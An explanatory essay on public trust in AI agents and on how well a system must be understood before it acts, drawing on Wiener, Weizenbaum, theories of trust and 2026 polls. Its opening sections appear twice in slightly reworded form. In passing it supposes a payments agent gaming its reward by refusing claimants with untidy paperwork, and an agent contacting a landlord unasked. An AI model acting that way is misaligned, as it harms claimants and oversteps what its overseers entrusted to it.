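# Public trust in AI and how well a system must be understood before it takes consequential actions

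## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as answering questions, writing software or sorting applications. Until recently, most people used them to produce text and then decided for themselves what to do with it. Companies and public bodies now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions through software tools, such as sending letters, moving money or deleting files.

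Nobody, including the companies that build them, can fully explain how AI systems arrive at what they do. How well must people understand a system before they let it take actions that matter? And how can citizens, most of whom will never inspect one, tell whether anybody understands it that well? People disagree about the answers, partly over facts and partly over values, but a fair amount of the disagreement comes from using the same few words to mean different things.

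### Written programs and trained models

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Suppose a benefits office pays housing support to people on low incomes, and its program contains an instruction to refuse any claim where the month's income is above 1,400. The program refuses a claim from a woman who cleans for two employers. An official who wants to know why can open the program, find the instruction and see that one employer paid her on the 1st and again on the 31st, so two months' wages counted as one month's income. The rule is unfair to her, but somebody wrote it, anyone with access can read it, and the office can change it.

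A trained model contains no such instruction. Its developers set up a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and let software find values for them. Most current chatbots and agents run on language models. To train one, the software takes a passage of text, hides the next word, and has the model assign a probability to every word that might follow. It then shifts the numbers very slightly in the direction that would have made the real word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In further rounds, the developers reward the kinds of answers or completed tasks they want. Then they stop changing the numbers and put the model into use.

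The developers can read every one of those numbers, but they can't find one that means "income limit". Whatever the model has learned about incomes is spread across many parameters, most of which also affect other things. No designer can point to the line of code that produced a decision, because nobody wrote such a line. Researchers can trace only part of what happens inside the model.

Programs written by people can also be very hard to understand. Eurozine puts the Firefox browser at about ten million lines of code and Google at roughly two billion, and adds that a single line can be impenetrable. Still, a person wrote each of those lines, usually for a reason, and someone with enough patience can find the one that matters. Patience alone is much less useful for understanding a trained model.

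### A payments agent and some definitions

Suppose the office now replaces its program with an AI agent. The agent reads the claim, opens the tax record and the bank statements, writes to an employer if a payslip is missing, and then either releases the payment or refuses it and sends the letter. It refuses the same cleaner. The reason may again be the two paydays, or it may be a phrase in her covering note or a chance resemblance between her bank statements and those of people who had cheated. The official has the refusal, the file and the billions of numbers, but can't tell from them which it was.

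Delegation means giving a system the authority to decide or act, with or without a person who can approve or reverse the result. The term covers both an agent that drafts refusals for an official to sign and an agent that stops payments itself while officials see only the appeals. The difference between these arrangements is less clear in practice than on paper, because an official with four hundred drafts to sign in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

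A consequential action is one that can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, money or safety, or that is hard to reverse. Whether refusing a payment is consequential depends on the claimant's circumstances as well as the size of the payment. A refusal that the office corrects after three weeks is a nuisance for a claimant with savings, but the cleaner could lose her home because her rent is due on Friday. An approval can also be consequential if the office later demands the money back.

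A system is opaque to people who cannot follow the steps from its inputs to its output, so opacity depends on who is looking. If the office keeps its 1,400 rule secret, the old program is opaque to the cleaner but clear to the programmer.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, including its training data, test results and inner workings. A system can be very transparent in one respect and still be opaque, although people often treat the two as opposites. For example, a developer could publish every parameter of the payments agent without anyone being able to understand any of its refusals.

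Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out what goes on inside a model. The word also refers to the research that tries to do this. Publishing a model's parameters gives researchers material to study, but does not by itself explain how the model works.

An explanation is an account, given to a user or an affected person, of why a system produced a particular output. For example, the cleaner's refusal letter may include the explanation that her income was over the limit. An agent can produce such a sentence fluently whether or not it matches the calculation, so a system can provide an explanation without being interpretable.

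### Wiener's warning about time

The worry is much older than these systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), adapted from a December 1959 lecture, Wiener attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene in its operation. He thought the public held this belief because it did not fully understand how modern machines work.

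He conceded that people may well be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they could never comprehend. But he objected that comprehending it may take far longer than the machine needs to finish the job, in which case criticism comes too late to matter. He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit a wall.

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers (draughts), developed at the computer company IBM. Such a machine scores each possible move and picks the highest. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum:

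score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as pieces gained or mobility, and each w sets how much that feature counts. The simplest type of machine never changes its weights, but a learning machine periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would have best fitted the won games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, these learning machines were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He took this as proof that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them. The designer no longer had a working understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reached its conclusions.

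People had at least chosen the features in the checkers program. In a present-day model, training produces the features as well as the weights, so the loss Wiener described is greater now than in his example.

I think the best part of Wiener's article is his answer to the objection that the operator can always switch the machine off.

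## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as answering questions, writing software or sorting applications. Until recently, most people used them to get text and then decided for themselves what to do with it. Companies and public bodies now also use AI agents, which can carry out actions through software tools, such as sending letters, moving money or deleting files.

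Nobody, including the companies that build them, can fully explain how AI systems arrive at what they do. How well must people understand a system before they let it take actions that matter? And how can citizens, most of whom will never examine how one works, tell whether anybody understands it that well? There is no agreed answer to either question. Some of the disagreement is about facts and some is about values, but a fair amount comes from people using the same few words to mean different things.

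### Written programs and trained models

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Suppose a benefits office pays housing support to people on low incomes, and its program refuses any claim where the month's income is above 1,400. A woman who cleans for two employers puts in a claim, and the program refuses it. An official can open the program, find the instruction, and see that she was over the limit because one employer paid her on the 1st and again on the 31st, which put two months' wages into one. The rule is unfair to her, but somebody wrote it, anyone with access can read it, and the office can change it.

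A trained model contains no such instruction. Its developers set up a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and use software to find their values. Most current chatbots and agents run on language models. To train a language model, the software takes a passage of text, hides the next word, and has the model assign a probability to every word that might follow. It compares the result with the real word and adjusts the parameters very slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In further rounds, the developers reward the kinds of answers or completed tasks they want. Then they stop changing the parameters and put the model into use.

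The developers can read every one of the model's parameters, but they can't find one that means "income limit". Whatever the model has learned about incomes is spread across many parameters, most of which also affect other things. No designer can point to the line of code that produced a decision, because nobody wrote one. Researchers can trace only some of what happens inside the model.

Traditional programs can also be very hard to understand. According to Eurozine, the Firefox browser has about ten million lines of code and Google has roughly two billion, and even a single line can be impenetrable. Patient reading alone still reveals much more about a traditional program than about a trained model, because a person wrote each line of the program, usually for a reason, and a reader with enough patience can find the one that matters.

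### A payments agent and some definitions

Suppose the office replaces its program with an AI agent. The agent reads the claim, opens the tax record and bank statements, writes to an employer if a payslip is missing, and then either releases the payment or sends the refusal letter. It refuses the same cleaner's claim. The reason may again be the two paydays, or it may be a phrase in her covering note or a chance resemblance between her bank statements and those of people who had cheated. The official has the refusal, the file and the model's billions of numbers, but can't tell from them which of these reasons led to the refusal.

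The office has delegated the decision, meaning it has given a system the authority to decide or act, whether or not a person can approve or reverse the result. Delegation covers both an agent that drafts refusals for an official to sign and one that stops payments itself while officials see only the appeals. These arrangements can differ less in practice than on paper, because an official with 400 drafts to sign in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

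A consequential action is one that can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, money or safety, or that is hard to reverse. Whether refusing a payment is consequential depends on the claimant's circumstances as well as the amount. A refusal that the office corrects after three weeks is a nuisance for a claimant with savings, but the cleaner, whose rent is due on Friday, could lose her home. An approval can also be consequential if the office later demands the money back.

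Opacity is a person's inability to follow the steps that lead from a system's inputs to its output, so it varies from person to person. If the office keeps its 1,400 rule secret, the old program is opaque to the cleaner but clear to the programmer.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, from its training data and test results to its inner workings. A system can be very transparent in one respect and still be opaque, though people often treat the two as opposites. For example, a developer could publish every parameter of the payments agent without anyone being able to understand the reasons for any of its refusals.

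Interpretability is how well people can work out what goes on inside a model. The word also refers to research that tries to do this. Publishing a model's parameters lets researchers study its inner workings but does not explain them.

An explanation tells a user or an affected person why a system produced a particular output. The cleaner's refusal letter may include the explanation that her income was over the limit. An agent can write such a sentence fluently whether or not it matches the actual calculation, so a system that provides explanations can still be very hard to interpret.

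### Wiener's warning about time

The worry is much older than these systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejects the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene in its operation. Wiener thought the public had based this attitude on an imperfect understanding of how modern machines work.

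He conceded that people may well be able, in principle, to eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he objected that understanding may take far longer than the machine needs to finish the job, so criticism would come too late to matter. He compared this to a driver whose car may already have hit a wall by the time he reacts to what he sees.

Wiener's main example was the checkers (draughts) program, of which the computer company IBM had developed very effective versions. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move and picks the highest. In the plainest case the score is a weighted sum:

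score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as pieces gained or mobility, and each w sets how much that feature counts. The simplest machines never change their weights. A learning machine stops from time to time, reviews past games, and works out which weights would have corresponded best to the won games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, the checkers machines could play markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that the machines had escaped the fully effective control of their makers, and that designers and operators were losing their understanding of many of the stages by which such a machine reaches its conclusions.

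In Wiener's checkers example, the machine could consider only a fixed list of features. A present-day model learns its features in training, along with its weights, so the loss he described now goes further.

An operator's ability to switch a machine off helps only if he learns in time that he should. Wiener compared an operator without timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he gets no signal of his body's position. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The benefits office could have the same problem over a shorter period. If its agent works through thirty thousand claims overnight, the letters will have gone out before officials turn it off in the morning.

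Wiener argued that understanding of machines should in general develop in step with their performance. He also argued that people who use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to intervene should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. For example, if the office rewards an agent for preventing overpayments, the agent could earn high rewards by refusing everyone with untidy paperwork.

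Much of this argument depends on speed and irreversibility. If the office held each refusal for two weeks and an official checked it properly, the cleaner would have less to fear from the machine's speed, even if the machine remained opaque. Wiener also gave no way to tell when understanding has kept "in step".

### Weizenbaum on incomprehensible programs and forbidden tasks

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966 and understood completely. ELIZA held typed conversations by following a script of rules. Its best-known script parodied a psychotherapist, mostly by repeating the patient's statements as questions. The introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), describes how people responded. His secretary had watched him build the program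 for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. A number of psychiatrists believed it could develop into nearly automatic therapy, and one group wrote of treating several hundred patients an hour. Other people thought it was a general solution to getting computers to understand language, although he had tried to say in print that no such solution was possible.

These anecdotes don't show how common such reactions were. Weizenbaum drew a political conclusion from them. He argued that public decisions about a new technology depend much more on the abilities people attribute to it than on what it can do, and that if the attributions are wildly mistaken, the decisions will often be wrong. He also set a condition for relying on autonomous machines, which here means acting on their output or letting them act. To rely on them out of anything better than "unmitigated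 despair or blind faith", people must explain to themselves what the machines do, and even how they do it. Most people can't, so they fall back on the only model they have, their own way of thinking, and credit the machine with far more ability than it has.

Weizenbaum understood ELIZA, even though its users didn't. In the book's chapter "Incomprehensible Programs", he also described programs that nobody understood. He had made the case four years earlier in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), which began with Mathlab, an applied mathematics program that he thought was in good order. Unless there is a programming error, a user who believes Mathlab has given a wrong result must be disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory, and can argue about that theory. But many government and military programs, he wrote, rested on no theory, including those used for target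 selection in Vietnam and war games in the Pentagon. Teams had strung techniques together over years until the programs worked. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had moved on, and no person or small team could understand its inner workings any longer.

As a result, Weizenbaum argued, decisions depend on rules that no one knows explicitly, and those rules become nearly unchangeable because anyone who alters a system without understanding it will very likely break it. He quoted Wiener's passage about delayed understanding and declared that the situation was "now upon us". He also made a point that is not in Wiener, that responsibility disappears. When his father settled arguments with "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He found no author to disagree with in the Pentagon's systems. The cleaner is in much the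 same position. She could have challenged the 1,400 rule as an unfair way to count wages, but the agent's refusal gives her no rule to challenge.

People had written those military systems line by line, but the systems became incomprehensible as they grew, aged and lost the staff who had worked on them. An MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), later analysed this problem in large, complex systems. A trained model is hard to comprehend as soon as it is finished, even while everyone who built it is still on the team.

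Weizenbaum's most famous claim goes further. In the preface to the 1976 book, he wrote that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not computers can be made to do them. He held this even though he grants, in a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, that computers can make judicial decisions. Elsewhere in the book he declined to call a computer's decision a "judgment", because logic alone produces it and it amounts to a calculation. His reason for ruling out some tasks, which appears in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*, is that no computer can confront human problems in human terms, so however intelligent computers become, their intelligence will stay alien to human concerns.

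The objection to an alien judge is separate from the complaint that AI programs are incomprehensible. If researchers learned to read every step inside a model, that complaint would no longer apply, but the objection would be just as strong. The two are easy to confuse. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as decisions that Weizenbaum would keep from computers, "especially because" large AI programs are incomprehensible.

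This argument looks weak when the benefits office is adding up wages, since most people want the sum to be right and hardly anyone wants a fellow human's sympathy. It has more force when the office must decide whether a family's circumstances are bad enough to justify an exception to the rules. Even there, a defender of the agent can say that the cleaner would prefer an alien system that errs rarely to an overworked official who errs often. Weizenbaum's principle rules out this reply without rebutting it, since he held that some tasks are off limits to machines however well they do them.

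### What is known, who knows it, and how much is enough

"Nobody understands these systems" can be a claim about what people know. The St Andrews slide gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov. A person may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move. Similarly, the payments agent's developers know how they trained it and can measure how often it errs on test claims. Knowing why it refused the cleaner is a separate matter, as is knowing what it would do with a type of claim that is new to it, and someone can know some of these things without knowing the others.

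The remark can also be about who has the knowledge. With ELIZA, Weizenbaum had all of it, and his secretary seems to have made little use of what she had seen. If the company that sells the payments agent is hiding a weakness, the office can find out by demanding disclosure, but this won't work if the company doesn't know about the weakness either. Weizenbaum blamed public misconceptions largely on computer specialists, whose claims the press amplified, and he wanted them to be modest and to state the limits of their systems plainly. That is sound advice about sharing knowledge, but it doesn't give specialists knowledge they lack.

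How well the office needs to understand the agent depends on the action. The office might need only a low error rate on past claims before it lets the agent release small payments, which it can recover if they are wrong. Before it lets the same agent cut off a household's rent payments or report a claimant for fraud, the office might want to know why the agent singles people out, and might want the claimant to know as well. More research into the model would help the office understand the agent, but it would not settle how large a risk of wrongful eviction to accept, because two officials could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about that.

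## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The cleaner can't inspect the payments agent, and the officials who run it understand only part of how it works, so all of them must decide how far to trust it. Trust is a willingness to risk harm from a system or institution because one expects it to perform as it should. Reliance doesn't require that expectation. The cleaner relies on the agent even if she thinks it is terrible, because the office offers no other way to get housing support.

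Trustworthiness means the properties of a system or institution that would make trust in it correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust justified if it is rational, for example because there is good evidence for it, and well-grounded if the trusted party is trustworthy. If the office tests the agent on 10,000 old claims and finds hardly any mistakes, its trust is justified. But if none of those claimants had two employers, the agent may still be bad at claims like the cleaner's, in which case the office's trust in it for those claims would not be well-grounded.

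### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Much of the research on trust starts from this definition, which was written for people who work together. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to the trusting party, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. For example, a claimant could be willing to let an AI agent decide a claim but never apply.

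Mayer and colleagues also listed three qualities that make a party seem trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular area, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. The office can measure the agent's ability by counting its errors. It is much less clear what benevolence or integrity would mean for a payments agent, but both apply to the office and to the company that sold the agent. We can ask whether the office wants to pay people what it owes them or to cut its bill, and whether the company would report a fault that it could hide.

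Trust is more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff keep quiet because they can predict what he will do. An agent that refused claims from everyone with two employers would be just as predictable, but those claimants should not trust it.

People can also cooperate without trust if someone will punish a cheat or if nothing important is at stake. Similarly, an office needs very little trust in its agent if officials properly recheck every refusal.

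Confidence is harder to separate from trust. Mayer and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who gives the example of leaving the house every morning without a weapon. Someone who never thinks about carrying one has confidence, while someone who knows that other people might let him down and still goes out unarmed is trusting them. The two words are interchangeable in everyday speech and in most reporting of polls.

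### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party that seems to act with a will of its own, and it's debatable whether a payments agent qualifies. The philosopher Annette Baier had already argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from mere reliance because it is reliance on another's good will. In her example, customers may have no choice but to keep buying from the local shop after somebody has poisoned food there. They can rely on poisoners' fear of the new security guards, but this isn't trust because it doesn't depend on the poisoners' good will.

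Baier's other example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. People who trust, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

Other philosophers extend the point to objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a broken alarm clock, which disappoints its owner but doesn't betray him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that many philosophers think people rely on chairs and the weather without trusting them. If these philosophers are right, the cleaner can only rely on the agent, and any trust she has is in the people behind it.

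Baier's account has well-known problems. Critics including the philosopher Onora O'Neill object that people trust strangers without assuming any good will. Relying on good will isn't enough for trust either, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting him. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* adds that most of the literature has ignored Baier's words "or at least let down", which set a weaker condition than betrayal. A system with a job to do might meet that condition. Some theorists require neither condition and define trust as the judgment that relying on someone carries little risk. People could then trust a machine as easily as a person, though critics reply that this erases the difference between trust and reliance.

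The agent might wrongly refuse the cleaner because it misreads certain bank statements. If the developer knew about this fault and sold the agent anyway, the developer has betrayed the office, and arguably the cleaner too. If the developer tested the agent carefully and had no way of finding the fault, the cleaner loses the same money, but it's hard to name anyone who betrayed her.

The view that trust applies only to people explains the case of the dishonest developer well, but it has more difficulty with the honest developer. Everyone involved in that case was competent and well-meaning, yet trusting them still gave the user a false idea of what the agent would do. Trust in a lift's engineers is a good reason to trust the lift, because part of their competence is knowing how it will behave. AI developers know much less about how their systems will behave, so trust in them is a weaker reason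 to trust the systems.

An agent also has more discretion than a clock. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. He may have good will, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to him. A payments agent that contacted the cleaner's landlord without being asked would fail in much the same way, whether or not it has a will.

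Whatever word the cleaner uses, she needs to know whether the agent decides claims like hers correctly and whether the office would admit and fix a mistake. She can learn little about one from good evidence about the other.

### Calibrated trust

The philosophical objection has troubled engineers less. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and the agent can be a machine. They argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for people to understand completely, as it is at the benefits office.

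On one account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust or doubt. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, and an official with 72 seconds for each draft may sign refusals that she doubts.

Lee and See examined how people can trust automation too much or too little. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

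Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) credits the ideal of an exact match between trust and capability to Muir (1987).

Trust can match a system's average performance and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the agent gets 99% of ordinary claims right, but only 70% of claims from people with several employers, who make up 5% of claimants. Its overall accuracy is:

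0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70% = 97.55%

An official who expects the system to be right about 98 times in 100 is correct on average but trusts it far too much in the cleaner's case. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person distinguishes between a system's functions when deciding how much to trust it. The official needs to distinguish between types of claim in a similar way.

Overtrust is also the reason to be wary of campaigns to raise public trust in AI. O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust for its own sake. If the agent handles claims badly, a leaflet that persuades claimants to trust the agent harms them, because fewer will appeal.

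*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) applies a related idea to AI, calling trust warranted if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Suppose claimants trust the agent because its letters are warm and polite, and it also happens to decide well. Their trust is well-grounded, because the agent deserves it, but it isn't warranted in this sense, because the same letters would have made them trust a bad agent. The office could check whether trust is warranted by testing a deliberately worsened version on volunteers and seeing whether their trust fell. An ordinary claimant can't do this. She sees perhaps one decision a year, so her judgment of the agent depends on auditors, journalists and officials who see thousands, and on whether she trusts them.

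### What the polls measure

Surveys of "trust in AI" mix several meanings of "trust". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. On average, the studies used the word more than 100 times each, although only about a tenth of them focused on trust. They used it for the reliability of systems and for trust in institutions, developers, and even chatbots that people treat as human.

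Two American polls from 2026 show the mixture. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* draws on a February survey of 5,119 adults. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports the results of Quinnipiac University's March phone poll of 1,397 adults, which had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

| Answer | Share of US adults | What it mostly measures | Source |
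|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 49% | Use, with or without acting on the output | Pew Research Center |
| Use AI tools for research | 51% | Use, probably with some reliance | The Decoder |
| Trust AI-generated information most of the time or almost always | 21% | Belief in the systems' ability | The Decoder |
| Think organisations that represent their interests are driving AI development | 5% | Belief in the developers' benevolence | The Decoder |
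| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | Doubt about the companies' integrity | Pew Research Center |
| Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% | Doubt about the government's ability | Pew Research Center |

Of the adults in the Pew survey, 40% thought AI would be worse for society, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Someone who expects AI to take people's jobs, for example, could hold that view and still think that chatbots are accurate and their makers honest.

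Confidence in the government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on which party holds the presidency. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, after a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one, the figures were 61% and 74%. The poll can't prove that the change of president caused the swing, but it's hard to think of a change in AI regulation that would have reassured one party and alarmed the other by so much.

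Overall distrust of companies was 59% in both years, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

### Using what one doesn't trust

In the US, 51% of adults use AI for research, but only 21% trust AI-generated information most of the time. At least 30% of adults therefore use AI for research without trusting it that much. This is not contradictory, though Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called it a striking contradiction.

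Suppose a woman needs a fact that takes 20 minutes to find by hand. A chatbot gives her an answer in 1 minute and she spends 3 minutes checking it. One answer in five is wrong, and then she has to find the fact by hand after all. Her average time is:

1 + 3 + (0.2 × 20) = 8 minutes

A user saves 12 minutes each time she uses a tool, but she would be foolish to trust it without checking its work. Because she checks, she is hardly vulnerable to the tool, and Mayer and colleagues consider vulnerability central to trust.

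Other people use AI because they have little choice, like Baier's customers at the shop. Their employer may require it, for example. Many users may also like the answers but distrust the company that supplies them. In Pew Research Center's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

The Quinnipiac poll found that Americans' trust in AI's information had barely changed, although The Decoder's headline reported a decline. The share using AI for research had risen from 37% in April 2025. The share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life also rose, from 44% to 55%.

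People can use a chatbot without fully trusting it because they can discard a doubtful answer before it does any damage. This is harder with an agent, whose decision may take effect before the person it affects can check it. The rise in chatbot use is therefore weak evidence that people would accept agents that decide things for them. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey respondents' support for a use of AI doesn't directly show that they intend to use it.

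### Wording, samples and countries

Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when. In their example, Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought it had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the reverse. Reporting only the last two figures would show pessimists outnumbering optimists two to one but omit the largest group.

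The Quinnipiac results have a similar problem. The headline figure of 76% combines Americans who trust AI-generated information only "sometimes" with those who trust it "hardly ever". Someone who believes a chatbot about recipes but doubts it about medicines might well answer "sometimes", and that is fairly close to calibrated trust.

Small changes in a question also affect what a survey measures. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026, it reported how many people "ever use" one. The share went from 33% to 49%. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the rise is probably real, because the older wording would also have counted people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

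News coverage can also misstate survey results. The Next Web reported that 42% of chatbot users use them to search for information, but Pew's figure was 42% of all adults, which is about 86% of the 49% who use chatbots.

Few studies recruit participants as Pew does, from a random sample of home addresses. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Another 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. Researchers have also done little to check that their questions measure what they are meant to. Two surveys can both report "trust in AI" when one had questions about accuracy and the other about the motives of technology companies.

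Findings from one country may not hold in another. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries, KPMG and the University of Melbourne likewise found more trust in AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Biały and colleagues note that people's trust in medical AI, for instance, may come partly from their trust in the healthcare system that uses it. The AI systems people use also differ between countries. The survey results therefore don't establish that Indians overtrust AI or that the British are too suspicious of it.

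None of these polls can show whether the public's trust is well placed, because the pollsters didn't compare people's answers with how well any particular system performed. The 21% of people who trust chatbots most of the time would be too few if chatbots were right about nearly everything people ask them, and too many if they were right about half of it.

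## How people judge what an AI system can do

Unlike pollsters, experimenters know which of a system's answers are right, so they can compare people's trust in the system with how well it performs. They can also change what people see of the system and measure how people's confidence changes. They have studied the clues people use when they can't inspect a system, such as how long its answers are or whether they have seen it fail.

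### What people think happens inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of the survey data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and use it to answer questions. People knew much less about how chatbots do this. The table lists the four descriptions of the process that they could choose from. The reanalysis does not cover what errors people expected, but each description suggests some.

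| What happens when someone asks a chatbot a question | Share who chose it | Errors this would lead someone to expect |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Entries that are out of date or mistyped, and no answer where there is no entry |
| It guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% | Wrong answers that read just like right ones |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Irrelevant replies to questions the scriptwriter didn't foresee |
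| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% | Slips and gaps in knowledge, mostly on hard questions |

Only 28% of people chose the accurate description, the one about guessing words, compared with the 25% expected if everyone had picked at random. People clearly weren't picking at random, though, since nearly half chose the database.

Someone who thinks an AI system looks up its answers in a database will probably take a detailed answer as a sign that there is an entry behind it. But a language model can give the title, date and page number of a book that doesn't exist. ELIZA and the benefits office's old program can fairly be described as following a script. Someone who thinks the payments agent works that way would expect an official to be able to find the line that made it refuse the cleaner.

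Developers call a chatbot's invented answers hallucinations. Only 51% of people knew what the word meant, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The reanalysis's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up goes too far, because someone could know this without knowing the term.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how they work. Among regular users, 27% chose the accurate description and 44% chose the database description, almost the same as everyone else. This is not very surprising, because the screen would look the same either way. The database description is also partly right for the many chatbots that search the web before they answer. But the model still writes the answer and can misreport what it found.

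The reanalysis suggests that the database picture leads people to trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, but these figures don't test it. Regular users are no more likely than other people to hold this picture, so it probably isn't why they use chatbots regularly.

A description can also change people's picture of a system. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Calling it autonomous made AI seem more threatening than calling it sentient did. Calling it sentient also made it seem more autonomous, even when the description didn't mention autonomy. Weizenbaum had noticed something similar in people who used ELIZA. These participants only read about an AI, and a description might matter less to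 someone who uses one every day. But a company that sells the payments agent as "autonomous" could change what officials think it can do without telling them anything about its error rate.

### Long answers

Most users can judge a chatbot only by the text it produces. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell from the text whether an answer is right. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions, with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

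The researchers also recorded each model's own confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. They then measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 75% to 78% for the three models' own confidence, but only 59% to 60% for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' probabilities were useful for identifying doubtful answers, but most of that information didn't reach the reader.

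In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

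When a person writes a long explanation, its length is a reasonable clue that they understand the subject. Someone who can write 115 words about two colliding carts probably knows some physics, but a language model can write that much whether or not its answer is right.

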